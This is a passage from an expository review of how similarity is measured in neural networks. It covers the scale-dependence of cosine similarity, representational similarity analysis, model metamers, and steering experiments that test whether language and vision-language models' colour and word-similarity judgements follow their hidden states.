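A deeper difficulty with cosines is that they can change without any change in what the network does. For example, a model's hidden states for three colours might be A = (1, 2), B = (1, 6) and C = (3, 2), and the next step might compute a score of 4 × (first number) + (second number). If we multiply the first number of every state by 4 and reduce its weight in the next step from 4 to 1, the cosines change but the scores stay the same.

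| | A | B | C | Scores | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (1, 6) | (3, 2) | 6, 10, 14 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Rescaled | (4, 2) | (4, 6) | (12, 2) | 6, 10, 14 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but A is closer to B in one and closer to C in the other. Someone who used cosines to decide which pair a network represents as more similar would therefore get opposite answers from the two networks.

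Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did the same to small trained networks. In an image classifier, Cain stretched some directions of the hidden states up to 20 times as much as others and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. The classifier's predictions stayed the same, but about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour. Rotating the hidden states without stretching them left all cosine similarities unchanged.

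Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, work out how far this freedom extends. They consider models that give an output y, such as the next token, a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final state for the input x and g(y) is a vector for the output. This family includes ordinary language models. If two such models assign the same probability to every output for every input, and their vectors vary in every direction of the space, then

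f(x) = A f′(x)

for some invertible matrix A, and the output vectors change in the opposite way to compensate. The fourfold stretch above is one such matrix. A model's probabilities therefore cannot settle the cosines between its final states. But they do settle anything that survives an invertible linear map, such as whether two states are equal, whether a linear probe can separate two groups of states, or whether the step from A to B equals the step from C to D.

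This result applies only when the probabilities match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can have nearly identical probabilities even when no linear map comes close to relating their states. They saw something similar when they trained an image classifier twice, with final states of only two numbers. The two networks had almost equal test losses, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Wider networks tended to agree more. The theory does not yet extend to earlier layers.

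Real transformers have less freedom than the toy example in some places. Many use RMSNorm, which divides each hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each number by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that the states passed between layers then allow reorderings of the numbers and flips of their signs, and also rotations if someone first folds the gains into the neighbouring weights. All of these preserve cosines. Stretching a single number is not allowed, because it changes the size that RMSNorm divides by. Inside a Llama-style feed-forward block, however, one can multiply any internal unit by a constant and divide the following weight by it, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes. Cosines between those internal values are therefore as arbitrary as the ones in the table.

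Training can also remove the freedom to change the scale of embeddings. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that cosines can be arbitrary in simple linear models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that cosines are meaningful if the training objective fixes the scale, for instance by forcing every vector to have the same length.

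For other cases Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. Two networks that differ only by an invertible linear map then have the same cosines. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the states hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise. In Cain's smallest network, it would stretch the least variable direction about 50 times as much as the most variable one. Another solution is to compare scores instead. In both versions of the toy example, the scores of A and B differ by 4 and those of A and C by 8, so B is closer to A as far as the next step is concerned.

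### When pictures and captions disagree

A system that handles both pictures and words may not have a single degree of similarity for a pair of things. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, compared the similarity between photographs with the similarity between their captions. Two city photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a building with a spire at night, had a similarity of 0.44. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the similarity was -0.06 between the images and 0.97 between the captions.

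These numbers come from two separate models, DINOv3 for the images and a small sentence encoder for the captions, so their cosines may not be on the same scale. But a difference of scale cannot explain the conflict, because the order of the pairs reverses. The city pair is more similar than the bird pair in the images but less similar in the captions.

There is also evidence from within a single system, CLIP, whose developers trained its image encoder and text encoder together so that matching pictures and captions would get similar vectors. The two encoders' similarity scores for a typical pair still differed by about 0.15, nearly three times the difference between two ordinary text encoders. Gideoni and colleagues think more training will not close the gap, because pictures and captions contain different information. The caption "green", for instance, leaves out the shade.

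But large conflicts are uncommon. The cosines differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of cases. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) had found good overall agreement as measured by CKA, which compares two tables of similarities and reaches 1 when they match. An image encoder and a text encoder scored 0.72 on 5,000 pictures with captions, and 0.01 after the researchers shuffled the pairs. Two representations can agree well over a whole dataset and still conflict about the particular pair in the question.

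### Inputs built to match

Most of the cases so far involve states that differ although we might want to call them the same. Metamers present the opposite problem. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart because the stimuli produce the same response at some stage of the visual system. For example, two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same green.

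In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for metamers in neural networks. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage, then started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the resulting image only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of images matched each other, and the network put it in the same category as the original.

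People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well when the match was at an early stage, but were near chance for the latest stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so each network seems to ignore differences that its task does not require it to ignore. Training networks to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

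Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. However, images that matched the activations of several convolutional networks at once were recognisable. Images matched to groups of vision transformers, the type of encoder most VLMs use, were not recognisable even when they looked natural. These tests used other networks to judge whether images were recognisable, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

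The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images as different as possible from the original that still preserved the network's response. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images much more often than they recognised metamers. A huge number of inputs must produce nearly the same late state, and each method finds only some of them. Metamers show that a network can produce almost the same state for a picture of a dog and for apparent noise, but not that this often happens with ordinary pictures.

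If a VLM's image encoder treated a photograph and its metamer this way, the answer "same" would be right about the encoder's late states but wrong about the pictures and the early states, which differ. Because the late states match only approximately, a later step could in principle amplify the remaining difference.

### Fixing the sense of "same" in advance

With 32 layers, three token positions and two distance measures, each used with or without subtracting the average, a researcher has 384 ways to compare two states. Even if none were related to the model's answers, about 19 would appear to be at the 5% significance level. The researcher should therefore decide what counts as "the same" before seeing the answers, or choose a definition on one set of inputs and test it on another.

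Which differences between states should count depends on the question. To find out what an image encoder preserves, it makes sense to count any difference that a well-tested probe can recover from the encoder's output. To explain a similarity judgement, it is usually better to count only differences that later processing can use, because a model may encode a difference that never affects its answer.

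For the two greens, a researcher could read the model's activations at the tokens that cover each square, in otherwise identical prompts, at a layer before the model computes its answer. The researcher would weight each direction in the activations by how strongly it affects the model's preference for "same" over "different", estimating the weights from other colours to avoid circularity. The greens would then count as the same if their weighted difference were no larger than the difference produced by moving a square a few pixels.

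## Comparing the answers with the hidden states

A rule for when two hidden states count as the same can settle the case of two greens, but testing whether a model's similarity judgements follow its hidden states in general requires many items. Researchers can do this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which applies Shepard's idea of comparing the relations between items.

### RSA on four words

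Suppose a model rates the similarity of each pair of words from "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" on a scale from 0 to 1, giving six ratings. A researcher then records the model's hidden state for each word at one layer and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of states.

| Pair | Judged similarity | Cosine similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.2 | 0.1 |
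| Cat and bus | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dog and bus | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Car and bus | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. The judgements average 0.4 and the cosines 0.3. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 0.44. The squared deviations add up to 0.64 for the judgements and 0.34 for the cosines, so the correlation is 0.44/√(0.64 × 0.34) ≈ 0.94.

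*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating ranks instead, because we seldom have reason to expect the two measures to rise in proportion. The rank correlation here is 0.90.

A correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the numbers. If the model halved all its ratings, the correlation would still be 0.94. RSA therefore can't show whether a model calls nearly everything alike, or where its criterion lies. The correlation also summarises all the pairs at once, so the answer about one pair may be badly wrong even when the correlation is high.

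### Neighbours and held-out words

Coarse categories can produce most of a correlation. For example, the two tables might cover 20 animals and 20 vehicles, with similarities in both averaging 0.6 within a category and 0.1 between categories. If each table also had independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two would correlate at about 0.86, although they share only the division of words into animals and vehicles.

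Nearest-neighbour overlap detects this kind of failure. For each word, the researcher finds the k most similar words in each table and calculates the share that appears in both lists. With k = 1, the tables of animals and vehicles would agree for only about one word in 19. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated tables of n items overlap by k/(n − 1) on average. With 5,000 words, that is 0.1% for five neighbours and 4% for 200.

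The weakness of this measure is that it ignores everything beyond the nearest neighbours. In the four-word example, the overlap is perfect at k = 1 because cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both columns, as are car and bus. Shuffling the four animal-vehicle cosines would not change that.

Another approach is to predict the hidden-state similarities of new words. The researcher fits an equation to pairs of training words, applies it to pairs of other words, and reports R² for the predictions. Because the equation can include several predictors, the researcher can measure what the judgements add to information available elsewhere. But a predictor that duplicates information already in the equation adds nothing, however accurate it is alone. A linear equation can also miss a curved relationship.

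### Pairs that share a word

The six pairs in the example are not independent observations, because each word appears in three of them. If the hidden state for "bus" were unusual, three cosines would shift together. The ordinary significance test assumes independence, so the probability it gives for a correlation of at least 0.94 arising by chance, about 0.002, is far too small.

A permutation test solves this by shuffling words instead of pairs, which preserves the dependence among the pairs. The researcher keeps one table as it is and reassigns the labels in the other, so that, for example, all the cosines for "cat" become those for "bus" and vice versa. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*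 to compare judgements with brain activity.

Four words have 24 possible arrangements. The real one gives the highest correlation, so p is 1/24, or about 0.04. Eight of the 24 give a correlation above 0.8, because lining up the two close pairs in one table with the two close pairs in the other is enough. Four words are too few for a serious test, since p cannot be lower than about 0.04. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, and their software requires 20.

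Treating pairs as independent can produce p-values that are far too small. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how two models represent 21 emotions, which form 210 pairs. It reports a rank correlation of 0.81 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Even a test that tried all 5 × 10¹⁹ arrangements of the 21 labels could not give a p-value below 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The similarity may well be real, but 21 emotions cannot provide evidence as strong as the reported p-value implies.

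A permutation test shows only whether two tables are related at all. To judge whether one correlation is higher than another, researchers can resample the items many times, each time drawing a new set of words from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating both correlations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) introduced versions of this that allow for new items and new participants together. In prediction tests, researchers should hold out whole words, because if "cat and dog" is a training pair and "cat and bus" is a test pair, the equation has already been fitted to data that include "cat".

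### Forced choice and free association

Schiekiera and colleagues studied eight language models and 5,000 common English nouns, using RSA, neighbour overlap and held-out words. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers collected over 17.5 million trials.

In the forced-choice task, a model compared a noun with all the others, in 313 lists of 16, and picked the two words in each list that were most similar or closely related to it. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for the noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Each task gave just over 600 usable responses per noun.

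The model doesn't directly rate the similarity of two nouns in either task. Schiekiera and colleagues counted how often each response followed each noun and gave more weight to responses that were unusually common for that noun. The weight was the logarithm of how many times more often the response occurred than its overall frequency would predict, with negative values set to zero. They then calculated the similarity of two nouns as the cosine of their weighted counts. "Cat" and "dog" count as similar if they lead to the same responses, even if the model never picks "dog" for "cat".

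The researchers extracted each noun's hidden state in four ways to account for the effect of surrounding text. The table shows the average correlation between the resulting similarities and those from each task.

| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences from the web, with the states averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A question asking what the word means | 0.43 | 0.18 |
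| The forced-choice instructions, without the list | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

For comparison, the study correlated each model's hidden-state similarities with those from three outside sources. Two were older systems: FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT, an early language model. The third was a consensus of the other seven models, made by averaging their hidden-state similarities over all layers. The correlations below are averages over the eight models, their layers and the four ways of extracting states.

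| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states | Overlap of the five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Forced choice has a much higher correlation than free association, but its neighbour overlap is only slightly higher. Free association is apparently almost as good at finding a noun's closest relatives but much worse at ordering the rest. This makes sense because the models gave only about 22 different associations per noun, so two unrelated nouns will often have none in common and get a similarity of zero. In forced choice, the model has to compare a noun with every other noun. If a noun has 50 close relatives among the 5,000, more than 90% of the picks must go to words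 only loosely related to it, and those picks provide information about distant pairs.

When the researchers compared only nouns within the same category, such as animals or foods, forced choice still did better in 20 of 21 categories and tied in the other, so its advantage does not come only from separating broad categories.

A correlation of 0.43 is still modest. Predicting a pair's hidden-state similarity from its judged similarity gives a typical error only about 10% smaller than guessing the average every time. The correlations also vary widely, from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged web sentences to 0.55 for gemma-2-9b-it with the forced-choice instructions. Noise in the answers lowers all these correlations. The question may lower them too, because the instructions gave "leash" as an example of a correct pick for "dog", and the two are closely related but not similar.

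### What the other models already predict

The other models' hidden states were a much better guide to a model's hidden states than its own answers were. Inspecting open models might therefore reveal more about how a closed model of this kind represents nouns than questioning the closed model would. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones as much as these eight resemble each other, which is uncertain for a much larger system.

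Schiekiera and colleagues measured how much the answers add by fitting their equation to pairs drawn from 4,000 nouns and testing it on pairs from the 1,000 held-out nouns. FastText, BERT and the consensus together reached an average R² of 0.569. Adding forced choice raised it by 0.022, and adding free association by 0.002. The gain from forced choice was much larger in some cases, with a maximum of 0.159 for gemma-2-9b-it with averaged web sentences.

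A correlation of 0.43 means that forced choice alone would explain about 18% of the variation in the hidden states (0.43²). Adding it to the other sources raises the share explained by only about two percentage points, so roughly nine tenths of what it explains was available without asking the model. The estimate is rough because the regression used unweighted counts and the correlation used weighted ones.

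These results indicate that a model's answers carry information about its own states, including some that other models' states do not contain. But we may learn little about this particular model from a good match between its answers and its states. If a model judges "cat" and "dog" to be alike, its states for the two words are probably close, but they would probably be close in any model trained on similar text. The most informative pairs are those for which the model's states differ from the pattern common to other models, because only these pairs let us tell whether its answers follow its own states or the common pattern.

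Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the eight models had produced a noun's set of similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. The models' answers therefore differ, but the differences need not come from how the models represent nouns. For instance, a model that chose more erratically would have lower similarities throughout, which a classifier could easily learn to recognise.

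Mur and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Sixteen volunteers arranged 96 photographs on a screen so that similar objects were close together. The resulting dissimilarities had a rank correlation of 0.39 with those between activity patterns in other people's inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The human activity patterns matched those of monkeys better than they matched the human judgements, partly because the judgements relied more on distinctions such as natural versus artificial, which were weaker in the activity patterns. A language model's judgements may likewise draw on distinctions that are weak in its hidden states for single words.

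Models can also share a similarity structure but behave differently. The two models in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* arranged emotions in nearly the same way but showed opposite patterns of compliance.

Researchers disagree about how much structure models share more generally. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a common representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues object that common measures of agreement rise with the width of a network even when the representations are unrelated, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers gives deeper networks higher scores. After they corrected for both, the evidence for convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*,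 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove the trend towards greater agreement in larger models. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, agreement still tended to rise with model size, so they consider the question open.

This dispute barely affects the 0.74 figure. A correlation between two tables averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the labels, whatever the width of the networks. Schiekiera and colleagues also averaged over layers instead of picking the best one, and their consensus comes only from language models, so it doesn't compare images with text.

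Schiekiera and colleagues point out three limits of their study. It covers only common English nouns, and even among these the correlation for forced choice fell from 0.47 for the most frequent third to 0.37 for the least frequent. The results may depend on how many candidates each list contains and how the researchers put the lists together. The analysis is also correlational, so it cannot show that the hidden states they measured produced the answers. Testing that would require an experiment that changes the states.

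### When choices and states disagree

In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues gave 32 language models a simpler forced choice, asking which of two options was closer in meaning to an anchor word. For each of 2,539 triplets, they had the majority choice of at least 17 people. On average, individuals agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

They obtained two choices from each instruction-tuned model. One was its answer to the question, and the other was the option whose hidden states had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. For models without instruction tuning, they used only the hidden states. The table shows how often the choices matched the human majority, using the best layer for hidden states.

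| Model | Hidden states before instruction tuning | Hidden states after tuning | Answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma2-9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Minitron-4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |

The smallest models' answers were no better than guessing, even though their hidden states matched people's judgements about as well as the largest models' did. Only 4% of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's answers were invalid, so invalid answers explain few of its errors. The four OpenELM models are a more extreme case, with almost no answers in a valid format even though their hidden states matched the majority on 77% to 81% of triplets after tuning.

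Linhardt and colleagues compared the models' answers and hidden states with people's choices, not with each other, but their figures give a minimum for how often the two differed. Qwen-2.5-0.5B's hidden states matched people's choices on 80% of the triplets and its answers on 44%, so the two must have differed on at least 36%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the minimum is 32%. In these models, an answer is therefore poor evidence of which option lies closer to the anchor in the layer that best matches people.

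A model's answers and hidden states can get equal scores and still disagree on many triplets. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 79% on both. Its answers and states would agree on every triplet if the errors were the same, on about 67% if the errors were unrelated, and on only 58% if the errors never coincided. Comparing the two triplet by triplet would show how often they actually agree.

The comparison also favours the hidden states somewhat, because the researchers tried many layers and reported the best, but made no such selection for the answers. With 2,539 triplets, the standard error of each score is just under one percentage point, so picking the best layer could plausibly add two or three points by chance. An increase of that size matters when comparing 82% with 83%, but it cannot explain a gap between 80% and 44%.

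The order of the options explains part of the small models' trouble. Reversing it greatly affected the smaller Qwen models' answers but had little effect on the other models' answers. The researchers randomised the order in their main test, so a model that always chose the first option would score about 50%, whatever its hidden states contained.

Models and people sometimes seem to disagree because they interpret the question differently. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but the hidden states of every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". Linhardt and colleagues suggest, from only a few examples, that people sometimes choose by association while the models more often choose by type.

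They also suggest that how well a model's hidden states match people may set an approximate upper limit on how well its answers do, though their own results include an exception. They tested two small models that were trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and that write out their reasoning before answering. The larger one's answers matched people 80% of the time, compared with 71% for its hidden states. These hidden states came from single words, without any reasoning, and the model may work out relations in its written reasoning that those states do not make obvious. Both models also started from versions specialised in mathematics, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

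### What instruction tuning changed

In most model families, the hidden states of instruction-tuned models matched people's judgements better than those of base models did. The gain was 11 to 14 percentage points for the Qwen models and 19 for Minitron-4B, but one or two for Llama and roughly zero for OpenELM.

Some of this may come from the text around the word rather than from the training. Linhardt and colleagues gave the untuned models each word on its own, but gave the tuned models each word inside a chat template, the standard text that marks a user's message. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, changing only the surrounding text raised the average correlation with forced choice from 0.35 to 0.46. Running the tuned models on bare words as well would separate the effect of the template from that of the training.

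*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also linked instruction tuning to more human-like answers. The researchers collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 models and used them to map 128 objects for each model. Instruction-tuned models were among those whose maps were most like people's. The researchers chose to work from answers instead of hidden states, partly because there is no general way to decide which layers of different models to compare. The maps therefore depend on both what a model represents and how well it can do the task, and instruction tuning could improve either.

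## Changing hidden states to see whether the answers follow

A model's hidden states and its answers both depend on the input, so they can correlate even if those states play no part in producing the answers. Suppose a VLM's hidden states record a square's exact hue in one part and its colour name in another, and the model compares only the names. Hues that share a name tend to be close together, so the model's judgements will also correlate with the hue part, even though erasing that part would not change any answer.

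Steering can detect this. A researcher keeps the picture and the question fixed, changes the hidden states along a chosen direction while the model runs, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Cacioli did this with the magnitudes of numbers. Researchers also use similar edits, called concept injection, to test whether models can report on their own states.

### Replacing one colour with another

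*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, by Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, applies steering to colour in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers edited the image tokens as they enter the language model.

The researchers first needed a concept vector for each colour, which is a direction in the hidden states that represents that colour. In one method, they generated pictures of a single coloured shape in many positions. To get the vector for red, they averaged the tokens for red shapes, subtracted the average of all tokens, and scaled the result to length 1. In the other method, they trained a probe to detect whether a picture of several shapes contained anything red, and used the direction it had learned. These probes classified at least 99.6% of new pictures correctly.

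To steer a token h from colour A to colour B, they used this formula, in which v_A and v_B are the two concept vectors:

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

The product h · v_A measures how far the token extends in direction A. The formula removes that component and adds the same amount in direction B. For example, if A is red (1, 0, 0) and B is blue (0, 1, 0), the token (5, 1, 2) becomes (0, 6, 2). The researchers applied the formula to every image token, but a token with almost no red component hardly changes.

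They tested it on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, and asked the model to name the colour of the main object in one word. They steered each photograph towards the other five colours, which gives 300 edits, and counted only photographs whose colour the model had named correctly beforehand. The table shows how often the model then gave the new colour.

| Source of the concept vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
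|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes, after removing irregular directions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

For the last row, the researchers kept only the part of each probe's direction that fitted a regular arrangement of the concepts. This helped in all three models, but it beat the averages only in InternVL.

The averages came from plain synthetic shapes with a single shade per colour, but they also worked on photographs with varied shades and lighting. This is good evidence that the models use these directions when they name colours. Shapes were much harder to change in photographs, where the best method for each model succeeded only 20% to 26% of the time.

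Adding a "blue" vector might make the word "blue" more likely without changing how the model processes the object. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) addresses this kind of worry by steering a yellow taxi towards pink and then asking what is unusual about the picture, a question that does not mention colour. Savietto and colleagues also ran a test with yes/no answers, in which they steered one coloured shape towards another, such as a red square towards a blue triangle. The model had to stop reporting the first shape, start reporting the second and still report an unrelated third object. A bias towards one word could not produce this mixture of "yes" and "no". Steering with averages met all three conditions 78% of the time in Qwen, 75% in Gemma and 36% in InternVL.

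### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

In the test with coloured shapes, probes trained on Qwen detected the shapes with 99.9% accuracy, but steering along their directions never worked. A simpler probe, which averaged all the image tokens, was only 88% accurate, but steering along its directions worked 53.5% of the time. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

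The direction a probe finds for a property can differ from the direction in which the hidden state moves when that property changes. Suppose that changing an object from red to blue raises the first number in its hidden state by 2 and leaves the second alone, while brighter lighting raises both numbers equally. The best probe for colour subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out the lighting. Its direction is (1, −1), whereas the difference between the average red and blue states is (2, 0). Pushing a state along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, so later layers may respond differently than they would to a real change of colour, which never lowers it.

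Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models, for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Because a stronger push also disrupts more of what a model does, they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In every combination of model and concept, the direction that steered best lay closer to the difference between averages than the direction that classified best did. When they also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the plain difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

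Savietto and colleagues did not equalise the strength of their edits in this way. Their formula moves a token in proportion to its component along the source vector, so the edits are small when tokens have only small components along a probe direction. Some of the probes' failures may therefore come from weak edits, a problem that does not affect the averages' successes.

### A warped circle of hues

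Savietto and colleagues made average-based vectors for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the standard hue wheel that graphics software uses. The vectors formed a closed but uneven loop. Hues that people call "green" were crowded together, so a step of a few degrees within green changed the vector less than the same step elsewhere.

The average cosine similarity of two hues fell steadily as the distance between them increased to 90 degrees. It then reached a minimum and rose again at some greater distances, which the researchers link to the finite-resolution theory of similarity. The pattern was nearly the same in all three models, whose similarity tables correlated at 0.93 to 0.98.

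Savietto and colleagues compare the crowding to categorical perception in people, for whom differences within a colour category seem smaller than differences across a boundary. They suggest that colour words warp the models' representations, but leave open whether the language model is responsible. The hue wheel may partly explain the crowding, because equal steps on it do not look equally large. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026) found that green covers a much wider range of hues than yellow for people too. Repeating the analysis with hues spaced evenly for human vision would show how much of the crowding remains.

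The vectors for greens are crowded together. If a model called two hues different only when their vectors were more than a fixed distance apart, two greens would have to be further apart on the hue wheel than two hues from a less crowded region to be called different. A threshold of the same number of degrees all around the wheel would suggest that the model's comparison does not depend on these distances.

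### Predicting choices and confidence

Savietto and colleagues then tested whether the vectors predict similarity judgements, using Nurisso and colleagues' task of picking the lettered square closest in colour to a target. They measured the model's confidence from its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Their measure, the logit separation, is the chosen letter's score minus the average score of the others. If the model gives A a score of 9 and B, C and D scores of 6, 5 and 4, the separation is 9 − 5 = 4.

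The similarity separation does the same for colours. It is the chosen square's similarity to the target minus the average similarity of the other squares to the target. If the chosen square has a similarity of 0.9 and the others have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the separation is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A low value means several squares match the target about equally well. The researchers calculated the separation once from distance on the hue wheel and once from the cosines between concept vectors.

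| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, from hue distance | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with confidence, from concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Choices predicted, from hue distance | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Choices predicted, from concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |

The concept vectors were clearly better at predicting how strongly a model favoured its answer, but hardly better at predicting which answer it gave. This can happen because the two measures usually rank the squares in the same order. If the target is green and three of the options are also green, both measures may rank the same option closest, but only the concept vectors capture how little the model's representations separate the three.

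The comparison somewhat favours the concept vectors, because the hue measure assumes that similarity falls linearly with distance. Fitting a curve to hue distance might have narrowed the gap in the correlations. Even so, the result is a reason to record answer probabilities as well as answers, since much of the agreement with the internal states was in the probabilities.

The vectors also predicted errors when the models had to say whether a picture contained, for example, a purple heart. Accuracy fell as the most similar other object came closer to the target in the hidden states. The correlations ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. These correlations are strong partly because the researchers grouped trials by similarity and averaged each group. Counting shared features might have predicted the errors about as well, since the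 similarity of two coloured shapes depended mainly on whether they shared a colour or shape.

All of this evidence about similarity judgements is correlational. Savietto and colleagues steered the models when asking them to name a colour or report whether an object was present, but not when asking which colours were alike. A model could use one set of directions to name colours and another to compare them.

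### Steering experiments on comparisons

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing test of whether representations of two objects produce a "same" answer. They trained image encoders, including CLIP's and DINOv2's, to classify pictures of two objects as "same" or "different" in colour and shape. They then searched for the parts of the hidden states that held each property. When two objects differed only in colour, they replaced the first object's colour part with one taken from another picture, where an object had the second object's colour. The answer often flipped to "same". In CLIP, this worked in the early layers but not from layer 5 onwards, by which point the comparison no longer depended on the objects' own tokens.

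Lepori and colleagues also gave both objects the same artificial colour part. Mixtures halfway between familiar colours had some success in making the model answer "same", but random vectors did not, even though both objects had the same one. The comparison therefore does not simply measure the distance between any two states.

In a harder task, the encoder had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. A probe could read whether a pair was "same" or "different" from layer 5 to the end of the network. Pushing the states along the probe's direction reliably reversed that judgement at layer 5, but not in deeper layers. A probe can therefore stay accurate in layers where its direction no longer affects the model's judgement.

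These encoders had been trained on the task for 200 rounds and could give only two answers, so a VLM that answers in words may work differently. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs directly. They showed a model two sample pictures and asked which of two other pictures belonged with them. One option shared the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, and the other reused their objects. In the larger Qwen3.5 models they examined, the hidden states grouped the pictures by objects in early layers and by pattern in later ones.

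Minegishi and colleagues call this evidence correlational, so they also edited individual attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. Switching off the three heads that most supported the pattern reduced the model's direct answers to chance. When the same edited model reasoned step by step, it chose the pattern every time. A causal result for direct answers may therefore not apply when a model reasons in text. The heads also acted at the answer position, so the edits affected the comparison or its result, not the representations of the pictures.

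*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that editing a language model's internal representation of the difference between two lengths changes which one it judges to be greater. The edits worked best when made at the end of the second quantity, where the model had already combined information about both.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, steered similarity judgements by changing the basis of comparison rather than the items. They asked three language models which of two round objects was more similar to a third, and tried to make the models judge by size or by kind, either by stating the basis in the prompt or by editing hidden states. Prompting produced more correct choices than any of the edits. With neither, the models mostly judged by kind.

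### An experiment on two greens

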